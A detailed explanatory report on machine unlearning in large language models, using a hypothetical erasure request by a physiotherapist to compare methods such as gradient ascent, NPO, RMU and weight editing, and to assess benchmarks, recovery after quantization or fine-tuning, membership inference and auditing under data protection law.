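Approximate unlearning requires the edited model to be statistically close to the retrained reference model. Write *U* for the unlearning procedure. It takes the deployed model *A*(*D*) and the forget set *F*, and returns an edited model, *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*). Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the established definition, under which two inequalities must hold for every set of outcomes *O*:

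P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) is in *O*] ≤ eᵋ × P[*A*(*R*) is in *O*] + δ

P[*A*(*R*) is in *O*] ≤ eᵋ × P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) is in *O*] + δ

The upper line keeps the edited model from doing things that a retrained model would hardly ever do, such as confidently naming Dahl's illness. The lower line keeps it from losing abilities that a retrained model would have.

Suppose that models retrained without her post would still name depression in 2% of answers about her health, because it is a common illness. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the edited model may name it in at most 2.2%. If the deployed model names it in 60%, unlearning should remove the 58 percentage points due to her post and leave the other 2.

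Checking this directly for a chatbot would mean retraining it many times, which would defeat the purpose. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all the methods with a mathematical proof are for simpler models, such as those that sort images into categories. Methods for large language models mostly replace the definition with a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. In their survey, Xu and colleagues give a general form, which without its optional extras is

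loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to reproduce the forget set, while the retain loss rises as the model gets worse at everything else. λ sets the weight given to the retain loss.

### What is in Dahl's forget set?

Research benchmarks make it easy to identify what a model must forget. TOFU, a widely used one, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the answers, so they know exactly what to remove. According to *ICCU* (2026), forgetting one of these authors means removing the name, birthplace, parents and works together.

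Dahl wants the model to forget only one fact. Her forget set would contain the passages that the company would leave out if it retrained, which are the forum post and any other text that reveals the illness. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a person's forget set is every text that contains the person's name. This rule is precise, but it can miss texts that refer to the person indirectly, a limitation noted in the paper. It would also include pages that Dahl wants people to find and texts about other people named Hanne Dahl.

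The developer would probably add questions and answers to the forget set ("Which illness did Hanne Dahl write about?" "Depression"), because the chatbot should stop answering such questions as well as reciting the post. The retain set is officially everything else in the corpus, but in practice the developer uses a small sample, ideally including text similar to the forget set, such as pages about other physiotherapists in Aarhus and other people's posts about depression.

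### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the forget set, shifting the weights to make each actual next token less probable. Its forget loss is the average of log P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the text to be forgotten and *x* is the prompt that leads to it.

In one step, the software might feed in "Hanne Dahl wrote that she suffered from", and the model might give "depression" a probability of 0.6. The software calculates how each weight affects that probability and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After the step, the probability might be 0.55.

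Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lowest value. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) point out in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that continued training can keep lowering a token's probability and quickly damage the model well beyond the forget set. Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the probability *p* falls, even though there is less left to forget. The slope of log *p* with respect to the raw score from which the model computes *p* is 1 − *p*, which is 0.4 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.999 when *p* is 0.001.

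It also lowers the probability of every token in the passage, including "wrote that she", which the model needs for other sentences. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, try to avoid this by hiding the nouns in a question and measuring how much the probability of each token in the answer changes. They then apply the unlearning step only, or mainly, to tokens that score highly on this measure and on the model's uncertainty. In Dahl's case, "depression" should score highly and "that" should not.

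### Adding a penalty for collateral damage

The obvious fix is to include the retain loss. At each step, the software takes one batch from Dahl's forget set and another from the retained text, calculates a shift for each and adds the two shifts together. The retain loss can be ordinary training on the retained text, or a penalty for any change from the original model's predictions.

This helps a great deal with general ability, but it protects only what the retained sample represents, and the knowledge most at risk lies close to the forget set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, used this kind of training to remove knowledge of famous people from a model. The score on direct questions about the person fell from 0.67 to 0.36, but the score on questions about neighbouring subjects also fell, from 0.75 to 0.58. For Dahl, the neighbours might include her former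 business partner, who has not asked for erasure.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which researchers introduced in 2024, makes the push fade as forgetting proceeds. It compares *P*, the probability that the current model gives to the text, with *P*₀, the probability under the original model. The forget loss for one text is

−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(*P*/*P*₀)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

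For each text, NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update by 2*q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the ratio of the text's current probability to its original probability, *P*/*P*₀, raised to the power β. With β = 1, the update starts out as strong as under gradient ascent, then falls to 18% of that strength when the text has become ten times less probable and 2% when it has become a hundred times less probable. NPO damages the model less because it mostly leaves alone text it has already made improbable.

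NPO typically fails by stopping too soon. Suppose Dahl's post is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.98. Once unlearning has lowered each probability to about 0.96, the whole post is a hundred times less probable and NPO has almost stopped. But each token is still by far the most probable at its position, so a model that always picks the most probable token would reproduce the whole post. A smaller β makes NPO continue for longer, and a later variant, SimNPO, corrects for length.

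Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a more direct stopping rule, which ends unlearning when the original token no longer dominates its most likely alternatives at a large enough share of positions. If a sentence has 20 tokens and at least 18 have a probability of one half or less, the chance of reproducing the sentence exactly is at most 0.5¹⁸, or about one in 260,000. This protects the wording well but not the fact, because a model that says "depression" half the time still reveals Dahl's condition.

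Di Gennaro and colleagues also observe that gradient ascent and NPO specify what should become less probable but not what should replace it. The probability taken from "depression" must shift to other words, and some of it may go to "cancer" or "alcoholism". If so, the company would have replaced a true statement about Dahl's health with a false one.

### Scrambling the model's internal representations

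A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which each layer updates before the model predicts a token. Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move its representations of the forget set towards a random list of numbers. A second term in the training objective keeps its representations of retained text close to the original ones.

In one step, the software runs Dahl's post through the model up to a chosen layer, measures the distance between that layer's output and the random target, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Later layers then receive noise instead of the information needed to work out what she suffered from.

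A model scrambled in this way can become incoherent or uncertain when Hanne Dahl's name comes up, whereas a reference model retrained without her data would treat it like any other unfamiliar Danish name. An attentive user might infer from the odd behaviour that someone had asked for her removal. The 2025 work on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding meaningful patterns in a model's representations, more sensibly moves the representations of a person towards those of people the model has never encountered.

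### Editing the weights that store a fact

Knowledge editing starts from the idea that some of a model's weight matrices work roughly like lookup tables. A list of numbers *k* that represents "Hanne Dahl" goes into a matrix *W*, and a list *Wk* that makes "depression" more probable comes out. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT look for the layers where this happens and change the matrix so that *k* produces a different output, *v*. In its simplest form, the edit is

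*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so a single calculation can replace many training steps. Here the developer has to choose what replaces the illness, for example an output that leads to "I don't know".

The same formula shows how the edit can unintentionally affect other people. For another person, represented by *k*′, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k*′/(*k*ᵀ*k*), a fraction that measures how similar the two representations are. If this fraction is 0.3 for another person named Hanne Dahl, the output for her changes by 30% of the intended edit.

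The edit also covers only one way of reaching the fact. A question about the physiotherapist in Aarhus who fell out with her partner in 2015 may produce a different *k*, and the model could still give the old answer. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *FIT to Forget* that edits to a small part of a model can leave the knowledge in other parts.

### When the company no longer has the post

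All these methods need examples of what to forget, called a forget set, and the company may be unable to build one. It may run a model that someone else trained, or the model's developer may have discarded the training corpus or deleted Dahl's post in response to an earlier request.

She could send the post in again, but Li and colleagues warn that collecting such texts creates a new store of sensitive material that someone could intercept or mishandle. A company also cannot easily tell whether a text belongs to the person who sends it. An attacker might try to make the model forget a competitor, or hide something in the text that damages the model.

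Li and colleagues therefore require only a name or a short description. Their software queries the model about the person many times and counts how often each detail appears. It keeps the details that recur, queries the model further about them, and uses the results to build a forget set and a set of neighbours to protect. For Dahl, the depression and the quarrel might appear repeatedly, while a dog called Bella might appear only once and be discarded as noise.

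Counting answers can miss information the model rarely reveals. If the model gives Dahl's private phone number in one answer out of a thousand, 20 questions have only about a 2% chance of revealing it. The company would then make the model unlearn what it readily repeats but miss the number, which an attacker could still extract by asking many more questions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured what happens when the forget set does not match what the model learned. They took 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five. The model had learned ten of the facts, but the request covered only five of those. In a second version, the request also covered the five facts that the model had never seen. They then applied gradient ascent for 60 steps:

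- When the request was too narrow, the average probability of the requested answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For facts about the same authors that the request left out, it fell to 0.624, about as much as for unrelated authors (0.658). The forgetting had not spread to the rest of what the model knew about the person.
- When the request also included facts the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about unrelated authors fell further, to 0.412.

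The second result fits gradient ascent, which makes the largest updates on improbable text. A person who lists everything she can think of may therefore damage the model more than someone who lists too little. Similarly, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of private information about one person are largely separate in a model, so removing Dahl's phone number probably would not remove her address.

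Kim and colleagues also build the forget set by questioning the model. They keep false statements that the model repeats consistently, because users would still see them, so the invented story about Dahl's licence would be included. Their procedure uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to organise the answers and write the questions. Another company that copied this procedure exactly might have to send Dahl's medical history to OpenAI.

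*Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for when the original texts are unavailable. The software uses the model's weights to generate substitutes for memorised personal details, then unlearns the relevant tokens. The results were close to those of unlearning with the original data.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, prepare for erasure requests by attaching an external memory to the model, with one entry for each person in the training data. When someone asks to be forgotten, they delete that person's entry and briefly retrain the model on the retained data and one new sample from that person. This was up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining. But they tested the method on tasks such as predicting a person's age group or facial features, not on language,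 and they do not guarantee that the information is gone. A chatbot developer would also need to have made an entry for everyone in its corpus, and such an index would be dangerous to keep.

### Hundreds of requests in a row

People other than Dahl would also request erasure. According to *ICCU*, updating a model for each request is impractical, so developers would have to collect requests and process them in rounds. Under the GDPR's deadlines, a company could hardly wait more than about a month between rounds, and each round would start from a model that earlier rounds had already altered.

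*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares handling unlearning requests in series with handling the same requests independently. At a similar level of forgetting, handling them in series reduced the model's general ability more, and the gap grew with each request.

Xu, Du and colleagues tested up to 300 requests in sequence, using short synthetic texts of personal, copyrighted and harmful content. The table gives the percentage of questions that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly afterwards. "Penalty" means that the method included a retain loss.

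| Method, after 300 requests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (CSQA) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model that never saw the forget set | 66.0 | 70.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 62.2 | 68.1 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| NPO with penalty | 61.2 | 61.0 | 53.0 |
| Weight editing (PISCES) | 25.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
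| FIT | 65.6 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent and weight editing reduced the model to chance-level scores on the two multiple-choice tests and left it unable to solve any arithmetic problems. FIT, the researchers' own method, did much better. It skips text that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler training where the model depends more on the text, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers each time.

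FIT still drifted away from its goal. It scored 0.90 after 60 requests and 0.73 after 300, on a scale where 1 means that the model treats the forget set just as the comparison model does. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.3% on arithmetic after 300 requests, against 84.8% for the comparison model. If one in a hundred of the deletion requests that OpenAI received in 2024 had required unlearning, the company would have reached 300 in about two weeks.

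Processing later requests can also undo earlier deletions, because the updates change some of the same weights. A careful company would check for Dahl's post again after each round, but it should have deleted the post by then. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats this interference as a central difficulty and presents a method that limits each update to disturb earlier deletions as little as possible. In the paper's experiments, two existing methods for sequential requests could not maintain both forgetting and the model's general ability as requests accumulated.

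Each time a new erasure request arrives, a company could return to the original weights and unlearn all the texts people have asked it to erase so far, rather than edit an already edited model. It would then have to keep both the original model and those texts.

### Removal, suppression and what the law asks

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has come to cover two different aims: removing the influence of particular training data from a model, and suppressing certain content in its outputs. Most unlearning methods for generative AI are designed to suppress content, including those that change the model's weights. The paper compares these methods to the training that teaches a model to follow its developer's rules.

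The right aim depends on the complaint. If Dahl objects that the company had no right to train on her post, stopping the chatbot from mentioning it does not address her objection. If she mainly wants to keep her patients from reading about her illness, removing the post's influence may not be enough, because the model could still produce the information from other sources.

Neither aim quite matches the legal test, which is whether anyone could reasonably get her data out of the model. Complete removal goes further than the EDPB's test for an anonymous model requires, because it would also eliminate the minute changes her post may have made to billions of weights, even if no one could learn anything about her from them. Suppression can fall short of the test, since the chatbot may stay silent while someone with the weights can still extract the post.

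Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance. They suggest that regulators might expect developers to make their best efforts at both removal and suppression, and not seek massive fines if outputs still resemble the deleted information. Several of the paper's many authors worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from such a standard, but their technical argument does not depend on those affiliations. The proposal resembles the CNIL's approach to proportionality, and the wording of Article 17 counts against both.

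### The dispute over the term

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, measured against a model retrained without that set. They would classify gradient ascent and NPO as likelihood suppression, RMU as obfuscation, changes to stored facts as knowledge editing, and training a model to refuse questions as alignment. They object that researchers often promise to delete data but report only that the model stopped giving the expected answers, which would also be true of a model that refuses everything.

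In response to the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model for comparison, they say researchers can openly use a substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment, or make a more modest claim. They think a reasonable compromise is to keep "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour", as long as the qualifier also determines what evidence a paper must offer.

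Researchers who develop these methods have made nearly the same distinction but use "unlearning" for the opposite half of it. Triantafillou and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind, published their proposal in April 2026, independently of Yoon and colleagues. They would call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the examples represent. If *S* is the set of examples the developer has, and *S*ᶠᵘˡˡ is every passage in the corpus that expresses the same thing, the goal of untraining is a model trained without *S*, while the goal of unlearning is one trained without *S*ᶠᵘˡˡ.

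Triantafillou and colleagues classify requests to delete a user's data as untraining. That fits someone who wants a company to stop using her posts, but it fits Dahl less well, because passages other than her post may reveal her depression. She needs something closer to what Triantafillou and colleagues call unlearning, limited to one fact about one person. Untraining has a clear boundary, though, whereas unlearning requires somebody to decide which passages belong to *S*ᶠᵘˡˡ.

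The choice of word matters when a company answers a request. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority about fine-tuning, which changes the weights, as most unlearning methods do. But the company offered it for correcting inaccuracies, not for deletion. If a company told Dahl in writing that it had unlearned her post, she would need to ask which passages it had used as the forget set and what it had compared the edited model with.

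## Can tests show that a model has forgotten someone?

Suppose the company answers both of Hanne Dahl's questions. Its forget set contained her forum post and two copies from other websites, and after unlearning, the chatbot did not name her illness in reply to any of 50 test questions. Article 5(2) requires the company to demonstrate that it complied, so this evidence has to satisfy a data protection authority as well as Dahl. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers have built many tests of forgetting and found many ways a model can pass while keeping what it learned.

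### Two hundred invented authors

Much of the research uses TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors that supplied the forget sets for several experiments described earlier. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed it to imitate the situation of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations, which the researchers had mostly fixed in advance. Since none of the authors exists, no model can have read about them elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on all 4,000 answers and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. They also fine-tuned the same starting models on only the remaining authors, which gave them a retrained reference model for each task.

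One test compares the edited model with a reference model using a number called the truth ratio. For example, one question asks about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented author who writes historical fiction. The software calculates the probability that a model gives to a reworded correct answer, and the average probability it gives to five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. It adjusts both for answer length and divides the wrong-answer average by the correct-answer probability, so a model that knows the answer gets a low ratio.

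Each model gets one truth ratio for every question in the forget set. A standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the edited model's ratios with those of a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. It returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality. Above the usual threshold of 0.05, the test does not detect a difference between the two models' ratios.

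None of the four unlearning methods crossed that threshold when the models had to forget two authors. Some did with larger forget sets, but the resulting models were useless. One ended an answer about an author's career with "running running running". These results are from 2024, but the task is still hard. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported forget quality generally below 0.01 for ten authors.

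A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and with a small forget set it can miss a large one. With 400 questions, the test detects a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, but with 40 questions the gap has to be about 30 points. If Dahl's request produced only three questions about her depression, the lowest p-value the test could return is 0.1, so a model that had forgotten nothing would pass.

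### News articles and Harry Potter

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses real text and sets six criteria for unlearning. Three concern the person whose data is removed, and say that the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training corpus. The other three concern the developer, and say that the model should keep its other knowledge and that the method should handle large forget sets and repeated requests.

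The news half of the benchmark uses BBC articles that are newer than the model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a forget set of 800,000 tokens and a retain set twice that size, and fine-tuned a reference model on the retain set alone. The other half does the same with the Harry Potter books, using a model that had not seen them. To measure copying, the researchers prompted the model with the start of an article and scored how much its continuation overlapped with the original wording. They scored answers to questions about the articles in the same way. The table shows some of the results for news. A privacy score of zero means that a membership inference test does no better on the edited model than on the reference.

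| Model | Copies forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Privacy score | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
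| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The reference model scores well above zero even though it was never trained on the articles, because some answers can be guessed and any two news stories share some wording. A score of zero is therefore a sign of damage. Plain gradient ascent had the best privacy score of the eight methods the researchers tried on news, but it also destroyed the model. NPO combined with training on retained text nearly eliminated copying, but its score on questions about the articles remained much closer to the original model's than to the reference's. If the same happened to Dahl, the chatbot would no longer recite her post but would still say what she suffered from.

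Shi and colleagues also processed four requests in a row, each to remove 800,000 tokens. The model's score on retained articles fell significantly as the requests accumulated.

### What later benchmarks changed

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, in one software package, which is now the official home of TOFU and MUSE. To check the measures themselves, they trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 on similar material without it. They then scored how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being guessing. The truth ratio scored 0.95, while simple overlap with the correct answer scored 0.79. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which is roughly how little of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest.

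In a comparison of eight unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark, the ranking depended heavily on how the measures were combined. SimNPO scored highest at 0.53, close to the reference model's 0.58, and gradient ascent with a retain loss scored lowest at about 0.01. NPO got only 0.15 because of its poor privacy score, but Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that it overtakes SimNPO if privacy is left out of the total. A company could therefore influence its result by choosing the measures, so an authority would need to fix them beforehand.

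Newer benchmarks test harder cases. RWKU, from 2024, tests the forgetting of real knowledge about 200 famous people and supplies no ready-made forget set. DUSK uses documents that share facts, and another benchmark consists of a stream of different requests. Researchers still rely on older benchmarks. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) both use TOFU.

TOFU has a reference model, which is fine-tuned without the text about the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues could easily produce it because TOFU's entire text is about 150,000 tokens, and they ran all their experiments on two graphics processors. For a deployed frontier model, producing the equivalent would take a months-long training run for each erasure request. Because developers would not normally have a reference model, Dorna and colleagues did not tune their methods on the measures that require one.

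Benchmarks closer to Dahl's situation tend to lack a retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues note that this is true of RWKU and WMDP, which test what a model learned in its general training, and that some later studies use TOFU but leave out its retrained reference model.

### Compressing the weights

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so weights that differed slightly before quantization can end up equal.

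Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied gradient ascent and NPO to the MUSE models and then compressed the resulting models. Where the methods included a safeguard for retained knowledge, the models kept on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget before compression and 83% after compression to four bits. The researchers explained that unlearning makes very small changes to spare the model's other abilities, so compression tends to round the edited weights and the original ones to the same values. This can happen without anyone attacking the model. A company could unlearn Dahl's post, test the full-size model, and then undo the work by releasing a compressed version.

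In a December 2026 preprint, *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan attribute much of this failure to the software. They examined seven public collections of unlearning code. When run on a single graphics processor, five of them store the weights in a 16-bit format during training and round each updated weight to the nearest value the format can represent. Near 0.1, these values are about 0.0005 apart, so the software rounds away a typical unlearning step of 0.00001 every time. Near 0.001, the values are close enough together for the step to survive.

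In the default settings for MUSE and TOFU, 83% to 95% of the weights did not change. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, where some four-bit formats are too coarse to preserve them. Yuan and Yuan instead rounded up or down at random, with probabilities proportional to how close each value is, so that small changes add up over many steps. On MUSE's news articles, this lowered the copying score after compression from 30.2 to 0.09. The corrected model had unlearned too much, with a privacy score of about 110, but the difference remained large in runs that they stopped earlier. In those runs, compression raised the copying score by about 25 points with ordinary rounding and by 2 with random rounding.

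This makes the 2024 result weaker evidence against unlearning in general, but it should worry anyone relying on a particular company's test. The same code can behave differently on one processor than on several, and the fault does not show up until someone compresses the model. The correction also mainly concerns copying. The model had kept many of the facts even before compression. With ordinary rounding, it scored 49.4 on questions about the forgotten articles before compression and 48.4 after, compared with about 33 for the reference in the MUSE paper.

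### Training the model a little more

Developers and their business customers also keep fine-tuning models after release. If unlearning has only hidden the information about Dahl's illness, a short round of this training may bring it back.

Dorna and colleagues tested how quickly unlearned TOFU models, drawn from a pool of about 400, regain forgotten material. They briefly trained each one on that material, along with a reference model that had never seen it. Any model learns something from such training, so they divided the reference model's gain by the unlearned model's gain. A ratio of 1 means the unlearned model had no head start. Measured by overlap with the correct answers, the ratio was 0.48, so the unlearned models regained the material about twice as fast as the reference model learned it. Measured by extraction strength, it was 0.68, a smaller head start. Fast recovery suggests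 that a model still had much of the knowledge when its earlier score indicated forgetting.

That experiment trained the model on the forgotten answers again, which a company would be unlikely to do with Dahl's post. But *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* summarises earlier studies in which training on related text was enough to bring forgotten knowledge back. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning image generators brought back concepts that the developers had removed. Dahl's information could resurface if, for example, a customer fine-tuned the chatbot on patients' stories.

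These experiments need controls, because if the extra text reveals the answer, a model that never knew it will learn it too. Xu and colleagues therefore want any model that is further trained or compressed to be compared with a reference model that has been treated in exactly the same way. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) can do this because it uses TOFU, whose reference model is available, but a chatbot company would not have one.

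### Other questions and other answers

The company's 50 questions probably all used the same language, gave Dahl's full name and asked directly for a fact. Unlearning may change the answers to such questions without changing the answers to others. Dorna and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rephrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Yoon and colleagues report that rephrased questions, questions in other languages and prompts that get around safeguards are often enough to recover "forgotten" content.

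Dahl wrote her post in Danish, and her patients would ask about her in Danish, but a company that built its forget set from English questions and answers might test the model only in English. A sensible test would use both languages and include questions that describe her without naming her.

The number of answers a test draws matters as much as the wording. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that always chooses its most probable token may start to answer wrongly while still giving the true answer the same probability as before. In their survey, Xu and colleagues list repeated sampling among the tests that have overturned apparent successes at forgetting, and they mention Leak@k, a benchmark that draws many answers from the same model.

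### Requests unlike the benchmark

Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU does not cover requests to forget a single fact, such as Dahl's. The benchmark also supplies exact sets of data to forget and to retain, which a company would have to assemble itself.

The models in TOFU and MUSE learned the material through recent fine-tuning, whereas a chatbot would have learned about Dahl during its general training. *Forget What Comes Next* notes that the knowledge WMDP tests also comes from general training. One kind of knowledge may be harder to remove than the other, and Xu and colleagues describe a benchmark designed to separate the two. A method's success in removing recently learned authors is therefore uncertain evidence that it can remove a post that was in the model's training data years ago, among billions of others.

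Real corpora also contain near-copies. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three image datasets and one question-and-answer dataset in which each item to be forgotten had several similar versions, such as paraphrases. They then unlearned only the original. Most methods left much of its influence in place, and the remaining versions could even make the original harder to remove. With images, even retraining from scratch left much of that influence, so retraining could also fail to remove Dahl's story if another forum member had retold it.

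### Membership inference

Another approach is to measure how well the model predicts a particular text, without asking the chatbot about its content. Models usually predict text from their training corpus better than comparable text that was not in it, so this measurement can be used to guess whether the text was in the corpus. This is called a membership inference test.

MUSE's privacy score comes from such a test, which compares a forgotten article with one the model never saw and records which is less familiar to the model. Before unlearning, the forgotten article was almost never the less familiar one. For the reference model, it was the less familiar one 47% of the time, close to chance, and this is the benchmark for success. After gradient ascent with training on retained text, the share was about 98%. The privacy score is the relative distance from 47%, which explains the values of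 about −100 and +108 in the table. At +108, the forgotten articles are less familiar to the model than news it has never seen, which identifies them as surely as their familiarity did before unlearning.

It is much easier to test whether a model was trained on a set of thousands of articles than whether it was trained on one post. Any threshold will produce false positives, texts that look familiar although they were not in the corpus. Dahl's post might be easy to predict because it consists of common phrases about depression. The model might also have been trained on a copy from another website, even though the company removed the original.

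To measure how often such mistakes occur, the company would need many texts that were certainly never in the corpus but otherwise resemble hers. MUSE had such texts because it split one collection of articles at random, yet it still warns that ordinary differences between two groups of text can shift the result away from one half. A company that compared old forum posts with recent ones might be measuring their age. Without reliable comparison texts, the false positive rate is unknown, and a positive result cannot prove that the company used Dahl's post.

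A negative result proves little either. A model may retain almost no trace of a passage it saw once, and unlearning can change the test score without removing the knowledge. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment on a medical question-answering system with 100 items to forget. After unlearning, the membership test score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, but the system still answered 73% of the questions about those items correctly. Dorna and colleagues found that membership tests separated their two groups of models very well, with most scoring above 0.9. But these tests were among the least reliable after compression or further training, and the researchers advise against relying on them alone.

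A statistical test also doesn't match the EDPB's test, which concerns what someone can get out of a model rather than what went into its corpus. If Dahl wants to know whether the company used her post, any copy of the corpus it still has is much better evidence. The statistical test matters more to her because it would reveal something about her health if it reliably showed that a post signed with her name came from a patients' forum, even if the model never repeated a word of the post.

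### What the unlearning itself gives away

Comparing the old model with the new one can reveal what the company removed, whether it used unlearning or retraining. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used such a comparison to infer the category of the removed data.

Even if a company replaces the old model immediately, the edited model might reveal what was removed. Zheng and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which sorted pictures into categories, such as handwritten digits. A developer had made each classifier forget an entire category. Across four standard collections of pictures and five unlearning methods, the attacks could effectively identify the missing category using only the edited model, though some needed full access to its weights and a few training examples. Finding one person in a chatbot is far harder than finding one of ten digits, so the result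 does not show that anyone could detect that a chatbot had been made to forget Dahl.

For a chatbot, comparison with the old version may be the more realistic danger, because users keep their old conversations and a developer may offer several versions at once. But an auditor also needs both versions, so the company should share them with the auditor in confidence and not make the comparison available to everyone.

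### The developers' answer

Researchers who develop unlearning methods have responded to these failures by running the tests themselves. Di Gennaro and colleagues compressed models treated with their self-stopping method. The score for answering questions about forgotten news rose by about 9 points to 28.8, still below the compressed reference model's 35.4. The copying score was 5.8, against 20.1 for the reference. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a way to find edited weights that can change slightly without the model recovering the forgotten data, so that rounding does little harm. Changing about 0.1% of the parameters substantially improved resistance to compression.

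Similar ideas aim to stop further training from restoring removed knowledge. Some researchers alternate between finding internal changes that bring the knowledge back and training the model to resist them. Models edited with PISCES, the weight-editing method that did badly in the experiment with 300 successive requests, regained less of the removed knowledge after further training than models treated with the methods its developers compared it with. But Xu and colleagues caution that resisting the attack used in training does not protect a model against others.

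Certified unlearning aims to give a stronger guarantee than passing tests can. It usually fine-tunes the model on the retained data while adding random noise, and a proof limits how far the result can differ statistically from a retrained model. *SoK* extends such a proof to recovery, with an upper limit on how much forgotten knowledge can return if the weights change by no more than a set amount. This addresses the right problem, because compression and brief training both change the weights.

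However, the guarantee holds only within a certain distance, and further training can move the model beyond it. The review's example is an image classifier with ten categories. The proofs also cover only the passages in the forget set. No certificate of this kind exists for a frontier chatbot.

Unlearning may be impossible to audit in some situations, even with a complete record of the training, according to a 2022 result cited by Maini and colleagues. An auditor who cannot tell from the finished weights whether a model has forgotten someone also has to check the procedure, including which data was used and which code ran.

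### An audit for one person

An auditor in Dahl's case could certify much about the records around the model. With access to the training corpus, the auditor could confirm that the post and the copies on her list are gone, and that the crawler will not collect them again. Her own chats and the chatbot's memory need a closer look, because summaries can remain after the original is deleted. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories and then deleted only the original entries. Tests could still extract about a fifth of the secrets from the worst-affected part of the memory. Rewriting the summaries halved that share, and deleting everything derived from the entries brought it to zero. An auditor can run this kind of check on a company's system with made-up data.

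The auditor could measure how often the model itself reveals the illness under stated conditions. If a prompt produces *n* independent answers and none mentions depression, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Even if the company's 50 clean answers had all come from a single question, they would rule out only rates above 6%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million answers, which would cost about $1,500 at the price assumed earlier for extracting a phone number. Access to the weights would make this cheaper, because the auditor could calculate the probability of particular sentences directly.

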